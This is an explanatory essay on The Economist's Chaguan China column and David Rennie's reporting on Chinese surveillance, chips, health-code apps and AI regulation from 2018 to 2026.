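# Chaguan, The Economist's China column, on Chinese technology and AI

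## What the column is and how it was written

Chaguan is a one-page column on China in The Economist, a London weekly founded in 1843. David Rennie, a British journalist, launched it on 13 September 2018 and wrote it from Beijing until 28 August 2024. Technology was only an occasional subject, but Rennie kept returning to it through his usual themes: how the Communist Party keeps order, what it wants from industry, and why relations with America soured. Since 2024 both the column and Rennie have turned to artificial intelligence. How far a reader should trust Rennie's judgments depends partly on how he gathered his material and what he looked for.

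Chaguan means teahouse. For the first column, which The Economist headlined "The original tea party", Rennie visited the Heming teahouse in Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan province. The city once had more than 600 teahouses, where people heard storytellers, did business or had quarrels mediated in front of a crowd. Governments disliked them. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist regime told managers to report customers who spread political rumours, and Maoist zealots closed teahouses during the Cultural Revolution. Rennie valued them as "a space that is public yet not state-controlled", and he thought the same spirit survived online and in the gig economy. He promised to write about "society, the economy and culture", and the omission of politics looks odd given what followed.

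He was an experienced columnist by then. According to CBBC's *David Rennie*, a short biography from a British business association, he joined The Economist in 2007 after postings for the Daily Telegraph that included Beijing from 1998 to 2002, and wrote The Economist's columns on Europe, Britain and America in turn. He became Beijing bureau chief in May 2018. According to the speaker's note for Miller and Rennie (2024), in *Getting China Right*, he was back in London after September 2024 as geopolitics editor, and from that October he wrote The Telegram, a new column on geopolitics.

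### How he worked

Rennie was the only author of the column, which ran to about 1,000 words and appeared most weeks, as Summers (2023) noted in *Shaping the policy debate*, a study of British reporting on China. Rennie's contacts and curiosity therefore determined what went in.

In *Exit interview*, an NPR broadcast of September 2024, Rennie described to Steve Inskeep one way of building a column. He was struck that Chinese births had halved in eight years, so he looked for a place that makes things for toddlers. He found a city that makes children's bicycles and visited a company whose business had shrunk along with the number of children. Its new factory was making tricycles for old people. Rennie started with the statistic and used the factory to illustrate it, so the factory is not proof of it.

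At other times the travelling changed his mind. Rennie told the podcast of Sinocism, a newsletter on China, that much foreign coverage early in the covid-19 pandemic predicted that ordinary Chinese would hate the harsh controls. When he went to villages where old men in red armbands guarded the entrances, he found that the strictness comforted people. He said he would not have worked that out from abroad, and he used the example when he argued with officials for more press visas. In early 2022 he was still calling the zero-covid policy "tremendously popular", but by the end of that year protests had broken out across the country and the controls had collapsed.

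He also talked to officials and scholars, often off the record, and to people he expected to resent the result. For a January 2022 column on online nationalism, he interviewed Sai Lei, a maker of nationalist videos, who recorded the conversation and released an edited version as an attack on him.

The hundredth column, *For the 100th Chaguan column, customers at a chaguan muse on life* (2020), is the most self-conscious example of the street interview. Rennie went to the Old Teahouse in Pengzhen, in rural Sichuan, where the first customers arrive at half past three in the morning. He asked customers about their own economic circumstances and whether future generations were likely to be better off than their parents. He didn't ask about the Communist Party's rule because he thought it "unsafe and unfair" to do so in public, and he called the exercise an unscientific survey.

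Jiang Huiyun, an 82-year-old widow, remembered a wedding feast of carrot porridge and thought life was far better now. She received over 2,000 yuan (about $300) a month in pension and benefits, and her grandchildren had degrees. But the family's rural household registration denied them many public services in the cities, and sending her great-grandchildren to high school would cost 30,000 yuan a year. A 59-year-old factory cleaner said each generation was doing better than the last. He had no retirement fund, and had gone almost three months without pay when covid closed the factory. Two 20-year-old students, who would not give their names, said life had improved and young people were under a lot of pressure.

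These interviews can't show what percentage of people hold a given view. The customers were people with time to sit in a teahouse, and the cleaner said that his own daughter was too busy working to visit one. The customers also knew that they were talking to a foreign reporter in a public room. Rennie found their answers "strikingly consistent", but that could be because they had similar experiences or because they had a similar sense of what was safe to say, and the method can't distinguish between the two. Its strength is showing how one person can feel both optimism and strain. Ms Jiang gave figures for both what she was grateful for and what worried her, and they show how a family can be richer than ever and still have to borrow for school.

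Such reporting has become rarer. Jane Perlez, a former Beijing bureau chief of the New York Times, told Czin and Hass (2026), in *What's lost when reporters leave China*, that only about 30 Western journalists remained in the country, and that surveillance teams usually manage to cut interviews off. Technology is a partial exception, because Chinese officials like foreigners to write about robots, AI, electric vehicles and batteries, which Perlez calls the "shiny bauble" beat. A factory tour is fairly easy to arrange. Finding out what people think of a life full of AI is much harder, so a correspondent in Beijing may see much more of the products than of the people who use them.

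### The farewell

By his own count, Rennie wrote 220 columns, from every mainland province and region except Tibet, for which he could not get a permit. China Heritage's *Xi Jinping's Empire of Tedium* includes the full text of the last one, in which he asked whether the world should admire or fear China's model of government. He credited the country with new mountain roads, cleaner air and safer streets, then described at greater length how the model harms people in the minority and how unwilling China's leaders had become to hear criticism.

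Rennie thought that "logic guides each side" in the contest between China and America. In his view, American leaders had good reason to be alarmed by Xi Jinping's ambitions, and Chinese officials were right to suspect that Washington wanted to slow any progress, including technological progress, that might threaten American security. A Chinese scholar had told him over dinner that America would let China be a "fat cat" that makes harmless consumer goods, but that it was natural for a country to want to be strong, like a tiger. Rennie closed by promising that Chaguan would return when his successor received a resident press visa, and it later did.

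### How negative was it?

Tim Summers, a China scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, has made the most systematic study of the column, in a report that King's College London announced on 11 January 2024. He and his student assistants used framing analysis to examine five British outlets, judging whether each article would leave a British reader with a positive, neutral or negative view of China. They read every Chaguan column from January 2020 to February 2023, for which they added the grades neutral-negative and neutral-positive.

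That came to 132 columns. Of these, 86 were about politics, 31 about society, eight about the economy and six about culture, which adds up to 131. The team coded 84% of the columns as negative and none as clearly positive. Four, all about culture, were neutral-to-positive. Summers gives those four as 1.5% of the total, but four out of 132 is 3%. The negative share was highest in 2022, when politics was also most dominant.

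In his chart of topics, relations between China and America come first, at 22%, and covid-19 second, at 12%. The chart has no category for technology. A column on surveillance cameras would presumably fall under "social control" and one on chips under relations with America, so readers can't tell from the study how often Rennie wrote about technology, or in what tone.

Summers warns that this sort of coding is subjective and needs a significant margin of error. His two results for The Telegraph's coverage of China in the first quarter of 2023 differ by 20 points, with 90% of articles negative in one and 70% in the other. He gives only one figure for Chaguan, but even a 20-point error would leave most of the columns negative, so the broad finding looks safe. The Financial Times's coverage was also mostly negative. The team judged 115 of 133 long articles on China published there between 2019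 and 2022 to be negative, or 86%. Only two were positive, and one of those presented BYD, a Chinese carmaker, as ahead of its foreign rivals.

Summers calls Chaguan well written and compelling, but he objects that British journalists choose the bad news and repeat loaded words ("authoritarian", "bullying") until a hostile picture of China seems normal. He argues that this narrows the policies British politicians feel able to discuss.

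### Complaints from two directions

*Final ‘Chaguan’ column’s China criticism unwarranted* (Cullen, 2024), published in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, attacked Rennie directly over his farewell column. Richard Cullen, an adjunct professor of law in Hong Kong, complained that Rennie blamed China's swagger for dividing the world and ignored seven decades of American swagger, with its wars and its 700-odd bases. He argued that colonial powers once sorted peoples into civilised and uncivilised, and that their successors now sort governments by whether they meet Western norms. He thought the West had lost any standing to scrutinise others because of its wars and its complicity in Gaza. He concluded that Rennie's understanding had "barely moved from the West-knows-best end of the dial".

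Some of Cullen's criticism is fair. Rennie wrote that China wants to be so powerful by mid-century that no country will dare to defy it, and he based this on his own reading of the country's "actions and words", without a supporting quotation. Cullen accused him of putting words in Xi's mouth. *West does not always know what's best* (Cullen, 2024), the version that China Daily's global edition ran a month later, omits this charge. But Cullen objects almost entirely to the standard that Rennie applied. He does not show that Rennie misreported an event, and he does not mention the passage that blames the Trump administration for expelling Chinese reporters and so giving Beijing an excuse to retaliate. Geremie Barmé, the sinologist who edits China Heritage, read the same body of work and found "deep affection" for China in it.

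In November 2025 the complaint was that Rennie had been too trusting. The article appeared in The Telegram, not Chaguan, but it used a familiar method. He had spent a week in Beijing with officials and scholars, and he reported their view that Donald Trump's second term was an opportunity for China. *When Two American Analysts Lecture The Economist About China* (Pekingnology, 2025) reproduces the exchange that followed on X. Dennis Wilder, who once edited the American president's daily intelligence brief, asked why Western reporters were so quick to believe "Chinese spin". Rennie answered that the column "reports a line being delivered", that readers could be as sceptical of it as they liked, and that such messages are worth hearing, just as party newspapers are worth reading. Peter Mattis, the president of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, then said that analysts at certain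 Chinese institutes are intelligence officers whose job is to influence people, and that the average reader of The Economist does not know this.

The newsletter defended Rennie, replying that the supposed spin was close to mainstream opinion in Washington and that assuming anyone who talks to a foreigner is reading from a script dehumanises Chinese people. This answers Wilder's criticism better than Mattis's. Readers can judge how sceptical to be only if they know who is speaking. The same applies to technology, where an official may want foreigners to think China is unstoppable and a company may want to look harmless.

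Cullen objected to Rennie's values, and Mattis objected to the labelling of his sources. Both could have a point, so criticism from both China Daily and American security analysts does not show that Rennie got China about right.

Rennie has been open about the column's values. He told Sinocism that his job was to explain how China sees the world and to reflect people's views faithfully, without promising to agree with them. "We're not anti-China, we are liberal," he said of The Economist, and he named Guantánamo Bay, Brexit and Viktor Orbán among other things it criticises on the same grounds.

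A liberal who reports on a one-party state through a pandemic will probably write a lot of negative columns. The count does not show that Rennie was wrong, because framing analysis measures the impression an article leaves, and Summers did not set out to check Rennie's statements against other evidence. Rennie's January 2023 report that hospitals in Henan province lacked painkillers was bad news for China's image whether or not it was accurate. The 84% figure is better evidence of what he chose to cover. Eight of the 132 columns were on the economy, so someone who relied on Chaguan alone would have learned much more about how the party controls people than about how Chinese firms get good at making things, and might have been slow to expect those firms to succeed.

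Tone is an especially poor guide to error in columns about technology, because a grim column can still assume that the technology works well. In his farewell, Rennie recalled women workers in Guangdong province whose bosses had cheated them of pension contributions. An algorithm spotted their online talk of petitioning the authorities, which was legal, and police raided their dormitories and strip-searched them. Any coder rating the column's tone would mark this passage negative, but it describes software that worked exactly as the Chinese state intended.

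## Rennie's columns on technology, surveillance and rivalry, 2018 to 2024

The Guangdong story takes up only a few lines of the farewell column, and Rennie seems to have written very little about artificial intelligence. When Chinese firms released their first chatbots in 2023, The Economist covered them in unsigned articles outside the column. *Welcome to ChatCCP* asked whether Xi Jinping could control AI without crushing it. *AI with Chinese characteristics* reported that Ernie Bot, made by the search company Baidu, would name Xi's mother but not his siblings.

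Rennie was more interested in which country depends on the other for technology, and in how the party watches and directs people. Two columns from spring 2023 cover these subjects, one by discussing trade policy and the other by discussing a pig farmer.

### Chips and supply chains

By early 2023 Western leaders had begun to talk of "de-risking" their relations with China. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used the word for a middle path. Europe could not cut itself off from so large an economy, but it did not want to depend on an autocracy that bullies smaller countries. In *Why China wants to be a risk*, published on 20 April 2023, Rennie called de-risking "an ugly name for an interesting idea". He wrote that it covered frank diplomacy, screening of investments, subsidies to bring industries home, bans on goods made with forced labour, and export controls. America,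 Japan and the Netherlands were restricting sales of the most advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, to stop China building potent weapons with foreign technology.

Rennie objected that China did not want to be de-risked. Some years earlier, Xi had called foreign dependence on Chinese supply chains "a powerful countermeasure and deterrent capability". He was also urging China to become self-reliant in key technologies. Together, these aims would make other countries dependent on China but not the reverse, so a government that reduces its dependence is taking away leverage Xi wants to keep.

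The column's best evidence concerns audits of Chinese suppliers. To mark National Security Education Day on 15 April, a powerful law-enforcement committee publicised the case of a Chinese supply-chain auditor. The authorities had punished him under anti-espionage laws for helping a foreign charity "concoct" allegations of forced labour in Xinjiang, the region where China has sent Uyghurs to re-education camps. A supply-chain expert said that Chinese suppliers used to tolerate foreign audits as a sign of quality control, but that asking about forced labour now endangered everyone contacted. An American law of 2021 barred goods from Xinjiang unless traders could prove that no forced labour had gone into them, so importers needed evidence that China would not let them gather. In ten months American customs agents had impounded almost a billion dollars' worth of goods, including solar panels.

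China made an exception for chips in late 2022, when it let American officials visit chipmaking firms to check that they were not selling American technology to military users. Rennie put this down to a contest of strength, since America dominated many fields of chipmaking and had threatened to blacklist Chinese firms. He didn't say so, but if China admits inspectors only while it needs technology that their government controls, every advance in self-reliance should make such visits harder to get.

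The same episode fits poorly with the headline. Washington was using Chinese dependence as a threat, which is what Xi hoped to be able to do with foreign dependence on China. Rennie presents the Western measures as defensive and Chinese ambition as the obstacle to them. *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, a study by CSIS, an American think-tank, dates the turning point to April 2018, when America imposed extremely strict export controls on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. According to CSIS, the shock led China's leaders to treat chips as a matter of national security and to expect worse. When much broader controls arrived on 7 October 2022, China's response had been under way for years. Self-reliance was therefore partly a reaction to American pressure, which the April column does not mention. Rennie was fairer on this point in his farewell, when he acknowledged that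 Chinese suspicion of Washington had a logic of its own.

He ended by predicting that China would call de-risking just another form of containment, and that decoupling would "not be easily avoided". Readers can check the first prediction against Chinese officials' statements. The second is harder to test because it has no date or measure. It would look wrong if trade and investment in sensitive technologies stabilised under the new rules, and right if the restrictions kept spreading, but many outcomes in between would also fit it.

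Rennie saw a similar mixture of strength and fear in China's rise as a naval power. For a column on the subject, he got a lift in the BMW of Wu Zhaozong, operations director of a ship-supply company in the northern port of Tianjin. As a boy, Mr Wu had watched his grandfather steer a horse-drawn cart through the same docks, followed by poor neighbours picking up horse dung and fallen coal for fuel. His company now secures giant wind turbines on ships bound for Chinese partners in Africa. Rennie thought deep insecurity partly guided the naval build-up, much as the wish to escape foreign pressure guided policy on chips.

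### Control in a Henan village

The Economist's *China's rulers play the law-and-order card, and lose*, published later that spring, is a useful companion to the Guangdong story because it has almost no technology in it. Rennie went to Niezhang, a village in the central province of Henan, and met a 57-year-old farmer he called Mr Tang. Too old to find migrant work in the cities, Mr Tang had put his savings and borrowed money into a smallholding, then lost 200 pigs to African swine fever. He had come home at the height of the zero-covid policy, when guards and volunteers in red armbands held coercive powers that Rennie thought China had not seen since Mao.

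Rennie argued that under Xi the party and state had pushed into every part of society and the economy. Zero-covid sped this up, and it continued after the pandemic. Beijing was now offering villagers better officials, agricultural officers with matching uniforms and identification numbers who would catch sellers of fake seeds and inspect animals for disease. The public reaction was mostly hostile. People nicknamed the officers *nongguan*, after the *chengguan*, urban officers notorious for violence against street traders. One agricultural official in Henan told Rennie that worried bosses had ordered him to post explanatory videos on his own social-media accounts.

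Rennie concluded from this that, after years of covid controls, Chinese people seemed ready to assume that officials would abuse any new power, whoever was supervising them. In the past, he wrote, they had tended to trust national leaders and blame local officials. He predicted, in effect, that professional law enforcement would not win the party new support. His evidence, one village and some angry posts online, is thin for a claim about the whole country, though he did qualify the claim with "seem".

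A smaller detail in the column better illustrates the limits of surveillance. China had declared no mainland cases of swine fever to the world animal-health body in over a year, although the disease was endemic. Rennie suspected that officials were quietly writing off backyard farms and hiding the results. A state can track its citizens' movements closely and still be badly informed, or pretend to be, when the news would embarrass the people who report it.

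### How the health code worked

An algorithm found the women in Guangdong, while men with armbands stood guard in Niezhang. The health code, a pandemic-era phone app that gave each user a colour, needed both software and guards. Researchers have described it in detail, so it can be used to test Rennie's picture of a state that reached deep into daily life, relied heavily on people to do so, and kept its new reach after the virus had gone.

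According to the University of Hong Kong's *Health QR Code*, Hangzhou, home of the technology company Alibaba, was the first city to build a health QR code, and a team there finished it in three days. Accounts of the companies' roles differ. CSIS's *China's Novel Health Tracker* credits both Alipay, Alibaba's payment app, and its rival Tencent, and adds that the State Council, China's cabinet, later adopted their rules. DigiChina's *China's COVID Apps* says that Tencent led the work and that localities developed their own versions. The covid functions were offered alongside services that people already used, such as paying electricity bills, booking hospital appointments and buying train tickets.

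Users registered with their real names and national identity numbers. Local authorities and technology companies then built a profile of each person from location, travel history, test results and other health data, the Deccan Herald reported. CSIS also lists contact history and body temperature. Users supplied some of the information themselves, so someone who hid a symptom might have kept a green code. *To curb covid-19, China is using its high-tech surveillance tools*, an unsigned Economist article from early 2020, describes a Ms Sun in Hangzhou who reported a runny nose on the app's self-assessment form. She had just returned from her native province, where she had met people from Hubei, the centre of the outbreak, and the app flagged her as a possible carrier.

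The South China Morning Post's *The colour-coded Covid app that's become part of life in China* explains that green meant no known exposure to a case or a risky area, and its holder could travel, dine and work as usual. Yellow or red could keep a person out of restaurants, hotels and public transport, and stop them leaving the city. People could appeal. There was no single code for the whole country. People travelling between provinces often had to download several local apps as well as a national one, and show green on all of them, according to Medical Xpress (2022). Many offices, restaurants and stations also made visitors scan a code for that place.

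In Shenzhen and Changsha, even people with a green health code could barely move around if their last test was too old. *Red, Yellow, Green*, by Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen, describes this in an essay about green codes that turned yellow without warning. Zhang's *China's Covid-19 health code* begins with William Wei, a Beijing resident who went for a run with his wife and could not get into the park after scanning the code at the entrance. She describes a conflict between people wrongly flagged as risks and officials who feared an outbreak, or losing their jobs, if they missed a case. That fear gave officials a reason to restrict healthy people, so such errors had a cause outside the software.

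The headline of The Economist's 2020 article used the phrase "high-tech surveillance tools". Liu (2021) disagreed with that sort of description in *Old Regime, New Tech*, arguing that the technology was neither homegrown nor cutting-edge and that China was still controlling people in the old way, with immense manpower. The Deccan Herald likewise mentions legions of local officials who enforced the codes and could quarantine residents. People also had to check phones at doors and take swabs. On this point, Rennie's descriptions of villages give a better idea of the system than his description of the Guangdong algorithm does.

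Simple software could still be a very effective means of control, because people needed it to enter almost any building. Medical Xpress reported that a man said to have been on the run for decades gave himself up because he could no longer enter shops or find work without a code. He couldn't safely register for one, so the app didn't need a sophisticated way to identify him.

### Acceptance and abuse

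In April 2020 TechNode (2020) reported that many Chinese people credited the system with letting the country out of lockdown after only a few weeks. Some commentators in mainland China were already worrying about a "digital Leviathan". One critic, Wang Rong, worked at the in-house think-tank of Tencent, which had helped to build the codes. He wanted privacy law closer to Europe's, with clearly separated duties for the different parties that handle personal data. Medical Xpress says that the authorities' success story, set against the chaos abroad, soon overrode such concerns. Guo, writing for the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech programme, finds strong public support for surveillance in China more generally and criticises the habit of depicting the country as a digital dystopia.

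This fits Rennie's finding early in the pandemic that strict village checkpoints comforted people. It is harder to know how much people supported the surveillance itself, because they were comparing the codes with a sealed city or an epidemic, and nobody offered them a version that used less data.

Buckley, Wang and Bradsher report in *China's Covid surveillance system could become a permanent fixture* that police had warned Xie Yang, a human rights lawyer from Changsha, not to visit the mother of a dissident in Shanghai. When he went to the airport, his health code turned from green to red, though his city had no covid cases and he had not left it for weeks. Airport security then tried to put him in quarantine. Mr Xie accused the authorities of meddling with his code. The timing makes that plausible, but codes also changed colour by mistake, and a single case can't settle whether they did.

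A scandal in Henan in 2022 did settle it. From April that year thousands of depositors tried to withdraw their money in person from at least four regional banks, which had frozen tens of billions of yuan, according to Pekingnology's *State media leading backlash against local abuse of China's health codes*. In mid-June depositors heading for Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, began to find that their health codes had turned red. For some, this happened only when they scanned the code at the railway station exit, and they could not leave the station. Patricia Thornton, a scholar of Chinese politics, says 1,317 people reported suspicious changes, some of them from as far away as Shandong and Liaoning. The local authorities punished five officials for tampering, CBS News (2022) reported, so there is evidence of the abuse beyond the victims' own accounts.

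The rules had done little to prevent it. The central government's national guidelines of December 2020 promised better data security and privacy, but the South China Morning Post's *China's Covid-19 health code system is ripe for abuse* points out that they had no clear provisions against using the codes for social control. In Guangdong, by Rennie's account, software found the targets. Officials in Zhengzhou needed no advanced AI because they already knew whom they wanted to keep away, and they used the colour of the health codes to stop those people at the station.

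The outcry was fierce, and state newspapers joined in. China Daily ran a commentary headlined "Tampering with health code is crossing the red line". People who had put up with the code as protection against a virus objected when officials used it to protect banks, which suggests that their consent had always been conditional. The episode also complicates Rennie's claim about trust. Central state media could still present the affair as misconduct by local officials, a distinction that, less than a year later, he thought exhausted citizens had stopped making. Online, though, some users were already blaming "unrestricted public power" in general.

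The government began shutting down the health codes, which had become unpopular, once zero-covid ended, although many of the commentators TechNode followed in 2020 had assumed they would outlive the epidemic. Oxford Analytica, in *China's new data capabilities will outlive zero-COVID*, expected the state to keep the data capacity it had built. Rennie's claim in the Niezhang column holds up better than the commentators' assumption because he was writing about the reach of officials, which a new rural enforcement service could extend without any app.

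### What six years had taught him

In his NPR interview with Inskeep in September 2024, Rennie began with visible, measurable improvements. "On many levels, China just works better," he said, citing fast trains, cleaner air and water, and taller children. Yet people became very anxious when he asked about business or their children's future. In Niezhang, officials fined a state-owned water-treatment plant in 2020 for releasing polluted waste into a river, but the plant stayed open because it had powerful local friends.

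Inskeep mentioned the security measures that remained after the pandemic. Rennie, who had written about them in his farewell column three weeks earlier, did not take up the subject.

Rennie was more confident about China's success in technology than he had been in many of his judgments about Chinese politics. He told Inskeep that China's leaders wanted to dominate the key industries of the future and had already done so in solar power. Prices had crashed, he said, and countries that wanted to go green would have to buy from China, which by his figure made more than 90% of the world's panels. In April 2023 he had described dependence on Chinese supply as Xi's goal, and he was now describing an industry where Xi had achieved it.

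He doubted that this would give ordinary people what they wanted. China was moving from assembly lines and construction sites to high-tech industry, which was not creating the jobs needed "to keep social stability going", and he expected the trade-off to play out over the next few years. Rennie's forecast can be tested, at least in part, by whether good jobs grow along with the favoured industries or graduates struggle to find work even as China comes to lead in one technology after another.

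Rennie said that China still welcomed foreign companies with a specific technology or investment that it could use. But given China's pursuit of self-reliance, those companies no longer had any confidence that they would be welcome in another five, ten or fifteen years, once Chinese firms had worked out how to do the same thing themselves.

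## The returned column and Rennie's later writing on AI, 2024 to 2026

Chaguan was back by mid-October 2025, a little over a year after Rennie's farewell. The Economist does not print its columnists' names, and it is not clear who writes the column now. Rennie had been Beijing bureau chief as well as columnist. *Simon Rabinovitch*, a short profile from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, lists Rabinovitch as the current bureau chief. He spent more than a decade in China reporting on finance and economics for The Economist, the Financial Times and Reuters. The profile does not mention Chaguan, though he would be an obvious choice to write it.

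Two of the new columns relate to technology, one from October 2025 and one from May 2026. They are too few to show whether the column's choice of subjects has changed since Rennie wrote it, but they differ from his work in what they treat as the problem.

### Patents and pay

The Economist's *Consequences be damned. China loves its own economic model* (2025) closely examines editorials on the economy that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main paper, ran from 30 September to 7 October. They appeared under the pen name Zhong Caiwen, which signals that they give the views of the party's top body for economic and financial policy. Senior officials were about to meet to draw up the next five-year plan. The editorials described an economy in great health that was moving from labour and heavy investment to innovation and green technology. As evidence they cited China's 70,160 international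 patent applications in 2024, 30% more than America, which came second. They treated weak consumer demand and American protectionism almost as inconveniences.

The columnist took all this seriously because it matched what Xi had been saying for years, and agreed that China's capacity for innovation was "extremely impressive". But property had long accounted for about a quarter of GDP, and its slump was dragging down incomes and spending. Innovation was raising incomes for a smaller share of the population. "You cannot eat patent applications," the columnist wrote. Rennie had made much the same point a year earlier, when he told NPR that high-tech industry was not creating enough jobs. Neither gave figures for how the gains were shared.

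The new columnist disagrees with Rennie about how much China's intentions matter. Rennie's 2023 column on de-risking depended on his reading of Xi's aims. The October column says it does not matter whether China is protecting itself from American pressure or trying to control choke points, because an economy that invests too much in cars and solar panels and holds back consumption will produce more than it can use either way. This argument is better than Rennie's in one respect, since anyone can measure output and exports, while Xi's motives are a matter of interpretation. The two columns agree about leverage. By October 2025 China was using its dominance in rare earths against America in their trade war, much as Rennie had feared.

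### A drone school outside Beijing

The Economist's *China knows that governing new tech can be harder than inventing it* (14 May 2026) begins at the Shenghang drone training centre in Hebei, the province that surrounds Beijing. The school has an open field for beginners, an obstacle course, and computers on which students learn to program distant flights. Its greatest asset is its location, because Beijing had just banned drone sales within the city for security reasons. The school's director, Bai Jiantong, said activity was beginning to move to Hebei, where the restrictions are looser.

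They are still tight. Every morning the school has to check with air-traffic control whether it can fly. It can fly no higher than 50 metres, and students must train for nearly three months and pass a tough test to get a certificate.

Foreign Policy, an American magazine, describes the same state's efforts to develop a "low-altitude economy", in which drones handle everyday deliveries and services. It calls the capital the one conspicuous exception and expected the rules there to amount to a ban on using drones. For the columnist, the school illustrates how officials everywhere have to balance the freedom needed for innovation in new technology against the control needed to prevent disaster.

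Beijing may not be the best illustration. The Ministry of Public Security justified its new drone rules by citing accidents and near misses, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). One drone had flown within 800 metres of a civil aircraft, and two others had collided and crashed onto a skyscraper in Shanghai. Such accidents could happen in any city, but Drew Thompson, a former Pentagon official whom the site quotes, thought the use of consumer drones in Ukraine must also have raised concerns about the safety of China's senior leaders. If he is right, officials had a reason to keep drones out of the capital that has little to do with how well they understood the technology or how much they wanted the industry to grow elsewhere.

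The column is more convincing about the stories that foreigners tell about Chinese regulation. In one story, China is unusually permissive because its legal system is underdeveloped, local governments compete for investment by letting entrepreneurs experiment, and nobody has to worry much about ethics or privacy. In the other, the party stifles China's technology companies because it can't tolerate powerful private firms. The columnist finds some truth in both. Officials describe their goal as *baorong shenshen*, "inclusiveness and prudence", which in principle means being open to inventions and careful about how people use them.

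The columnist argues that, in practice, China usually chooses caution. It once barely regulated cryptocurrencies, then banned them. It cracked down on internet giants when they moved into bank-style lending, and it limits the time children can spend on online games. It is now slowing the rollout of self-driving cars, although it makes about 70% of the world's electric vehicles and many of the sensors that self-driving cars need. After two notorious accidents, regulators drafted rules for "Level 3" cars, which drive themselves while the driver stays alert. The rules, due to take effect in 2027, will require the car to come to a safe stop if the driver does not respond promptly to a warning.

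These examples don't quite prove the general rule. Cryptocurrency, online lending and games all ended in restriction, and a list that began with electric vehicles would give a different impression. The driving rule is also rather mild. Few governments would want cars on the road that can't stop safely when the driver fails to react, and a carmaker may prefer a clear standard to guessing what officials will do after the next crash.

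Chinese scholars explain the stop-start pattern with an idea from David Collingridge, who taught at Aston University. In the 1980s he observed that a young technology is hard to regulate well because nobody can foresee how it will develop. By the time its effects are visible, it may have spread so widely that regulating it is extremely difficult. Since the rise of generative AI, Chinese scholars have written scores of papers on whether regulators can escape this "Collingridge dilemma". In March 2026 Fudan University in Shanghai held a forum on how it applies to AI, where scholars more or less agreed that regulation was bound to lag. The columnist adds that when Chinese officials do step in, they tend to over-correct for having been lax.

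### Jobs and AI agents

The May column describes a more conservative streak in China's approach to AI than many observers had assumed. They thought China wanted to lead in AI so badly that it would tolerate mass job losses. In April a court ruled that companies could not fire employees in order to replace them with AI. After a brief craze for downloading AI agents, models that can make decisions themselves, the government announced that agents would need human oversight and that it would set up a national register of them.

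The caution about jobs was older than the column suggests. *Technological trade-offs*, an unsigned Economist article from April 2026, reports that Beijing's city government had published a similar ruling the previous December. A commentary in state media said firms that dismissed such workers were "offloading" the risks of new technology onto people they had a duty to protect. The article also gives a less cheerful explanation of the agent craze. People had queued outside Tencent's offices during the rush for an agent called OpenClaw, and one observer thought this was closer to "grassroots career anxiety" than to enthusiasm. In the following weeks, the government asked a group of experts to propose safety standards and rules for how agents behave.

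So officials had at least two worries, that AI would put people out of work and that it would do something dangerous. A ban on dismissals only partly addresses the first. It may protect people who already have jobs, but employers can still choose not to hire, which does not help the graduates whose prospects worried Rennie. The columnist doesn't discuss this, and leaves open whether the caution is wise or timid, saying the answer may depend on how fast foreign rivals move.

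The column ends with Chinese officials "fumbling in the dark", like so many others. They seem far less capable than the efficient surveillance state in Rennie's Guangdong story. He usually wrote about technology as something the party used on people, but in May 2026 he describes technology the party can't fully control. The reporting is thinner than in his best columns. Mr Bai is the only person interviewed by name, and a drone school belongs to what Jane Perlez called the "shiny bauble" beat. The column includes nobody who lost a job to AI or feared losing one.

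### China's offer to the world

Rennie's work since leaving Beijing has been about relations between states. Officials and scholars he met there in November 2025 told him that Donald Trump was not ideological and saw Xi as a peer, but Pekingnology also quotes Rennie as saying that they found Trump unreliable and were debating how to use him.

*America's quest for AI dominance is scary. China is not the solution*, an Economist article from July 2026, starts from the premise that America is unreliable. A copy that circulated on a web forum has no byline or column name. The subject would suit The Telegram, and the opening joke, in which Xi abandons his speech and sings a hippy anthem in a "rich baritone", is in Rennie's manner, but this isn't enough to establish that he wrote it.

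The article appeared just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, due to open in Shanghai on 17 July. In the preceding weeks the Trump administration had revoked access to powerful AI tools when it thought national security or American "AI dominance" required it. Some people in Europe and other Western democracies were therefore interested in using Chinese models to avoid depending entirely on America. China was presenting itself as the generous alternative. Many of its best models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, and officials called such technology a "shared asset for all humanity", especially for users in poorer countries. Party media promised "global AI for good" and said that "those who walk together go far".

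The author calls such phrases vapid, and they do commit China to very little. The case against relying on China then has three parts.

The first is political control. Chinese AI companies must uphold national security, social stability and "core socialist values", and regulators test their products with tricky political questions. American researchers found that Miiloo, a talking doll exported from China, would tell a child that Taiwan "is an inalienable part of China".

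China's top models were still behind the best American ones, so it made sense for Chinese firms to attract foreign customers with cheaper, open models that those customers could run themselves. At home, planners wanted companies to build applications that would raise productivity and consumption, and cheap open tools helped with that too.

The author also doubted that the openness would last. In April regulators had ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, although its Chinese co-founders had moved it to Singapore. China then tightened its rules on all cross-border AI deals, and in July Reuters reported that regulators had discussed with companies whether to limit foreigners' access to the most advanced models. The author concluded that party chiefs would choose control "in an instant" if openness ever clashed with security or political power.

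The weak point is that the author treats two kinds of dependence as much the same. An American company can cut off a customer who uses its model over the internet, but Beijing can't take back an open-weight model that a foreign company has already downloaded. It can only withhold the next one. That would still hurt, because old models fall behind quickly, but it is a smaller risk than losing a service overnight. The doll is a fair warning about bias in ready-made products, but a company running its own copy of a model can at least test it and try to change how it answers.

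### The case for taking China seriously

China's sincerity matters a good deal to people who want to slow AI down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears them argue that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does too, and China won't. He has met many clever people in the AI industry who defend American strategy this way just after saying they are not experts on China.

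One alternative is to see China as pragmatic. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, places China's approach to AI in a long history of treating science as a means of development and state-building. He begins in 1984, when Beijing opened a modern subway line with a porcelain mural of papermaking, printing, the compass and gunpowder at one of its stations. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that government policy and constraints on the industry together push Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress.

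The July author would accept most of this, having called openness a rational strategy for companies that are behind. An offer that serves China's own interests may be more dependable than a gift while those interests last, but the author would reply that they won't last, because a China that caught up would have less reason to share. The Manus order and the reported talks about restricting access support that reply, though in July the restrictions were still only under discussion.

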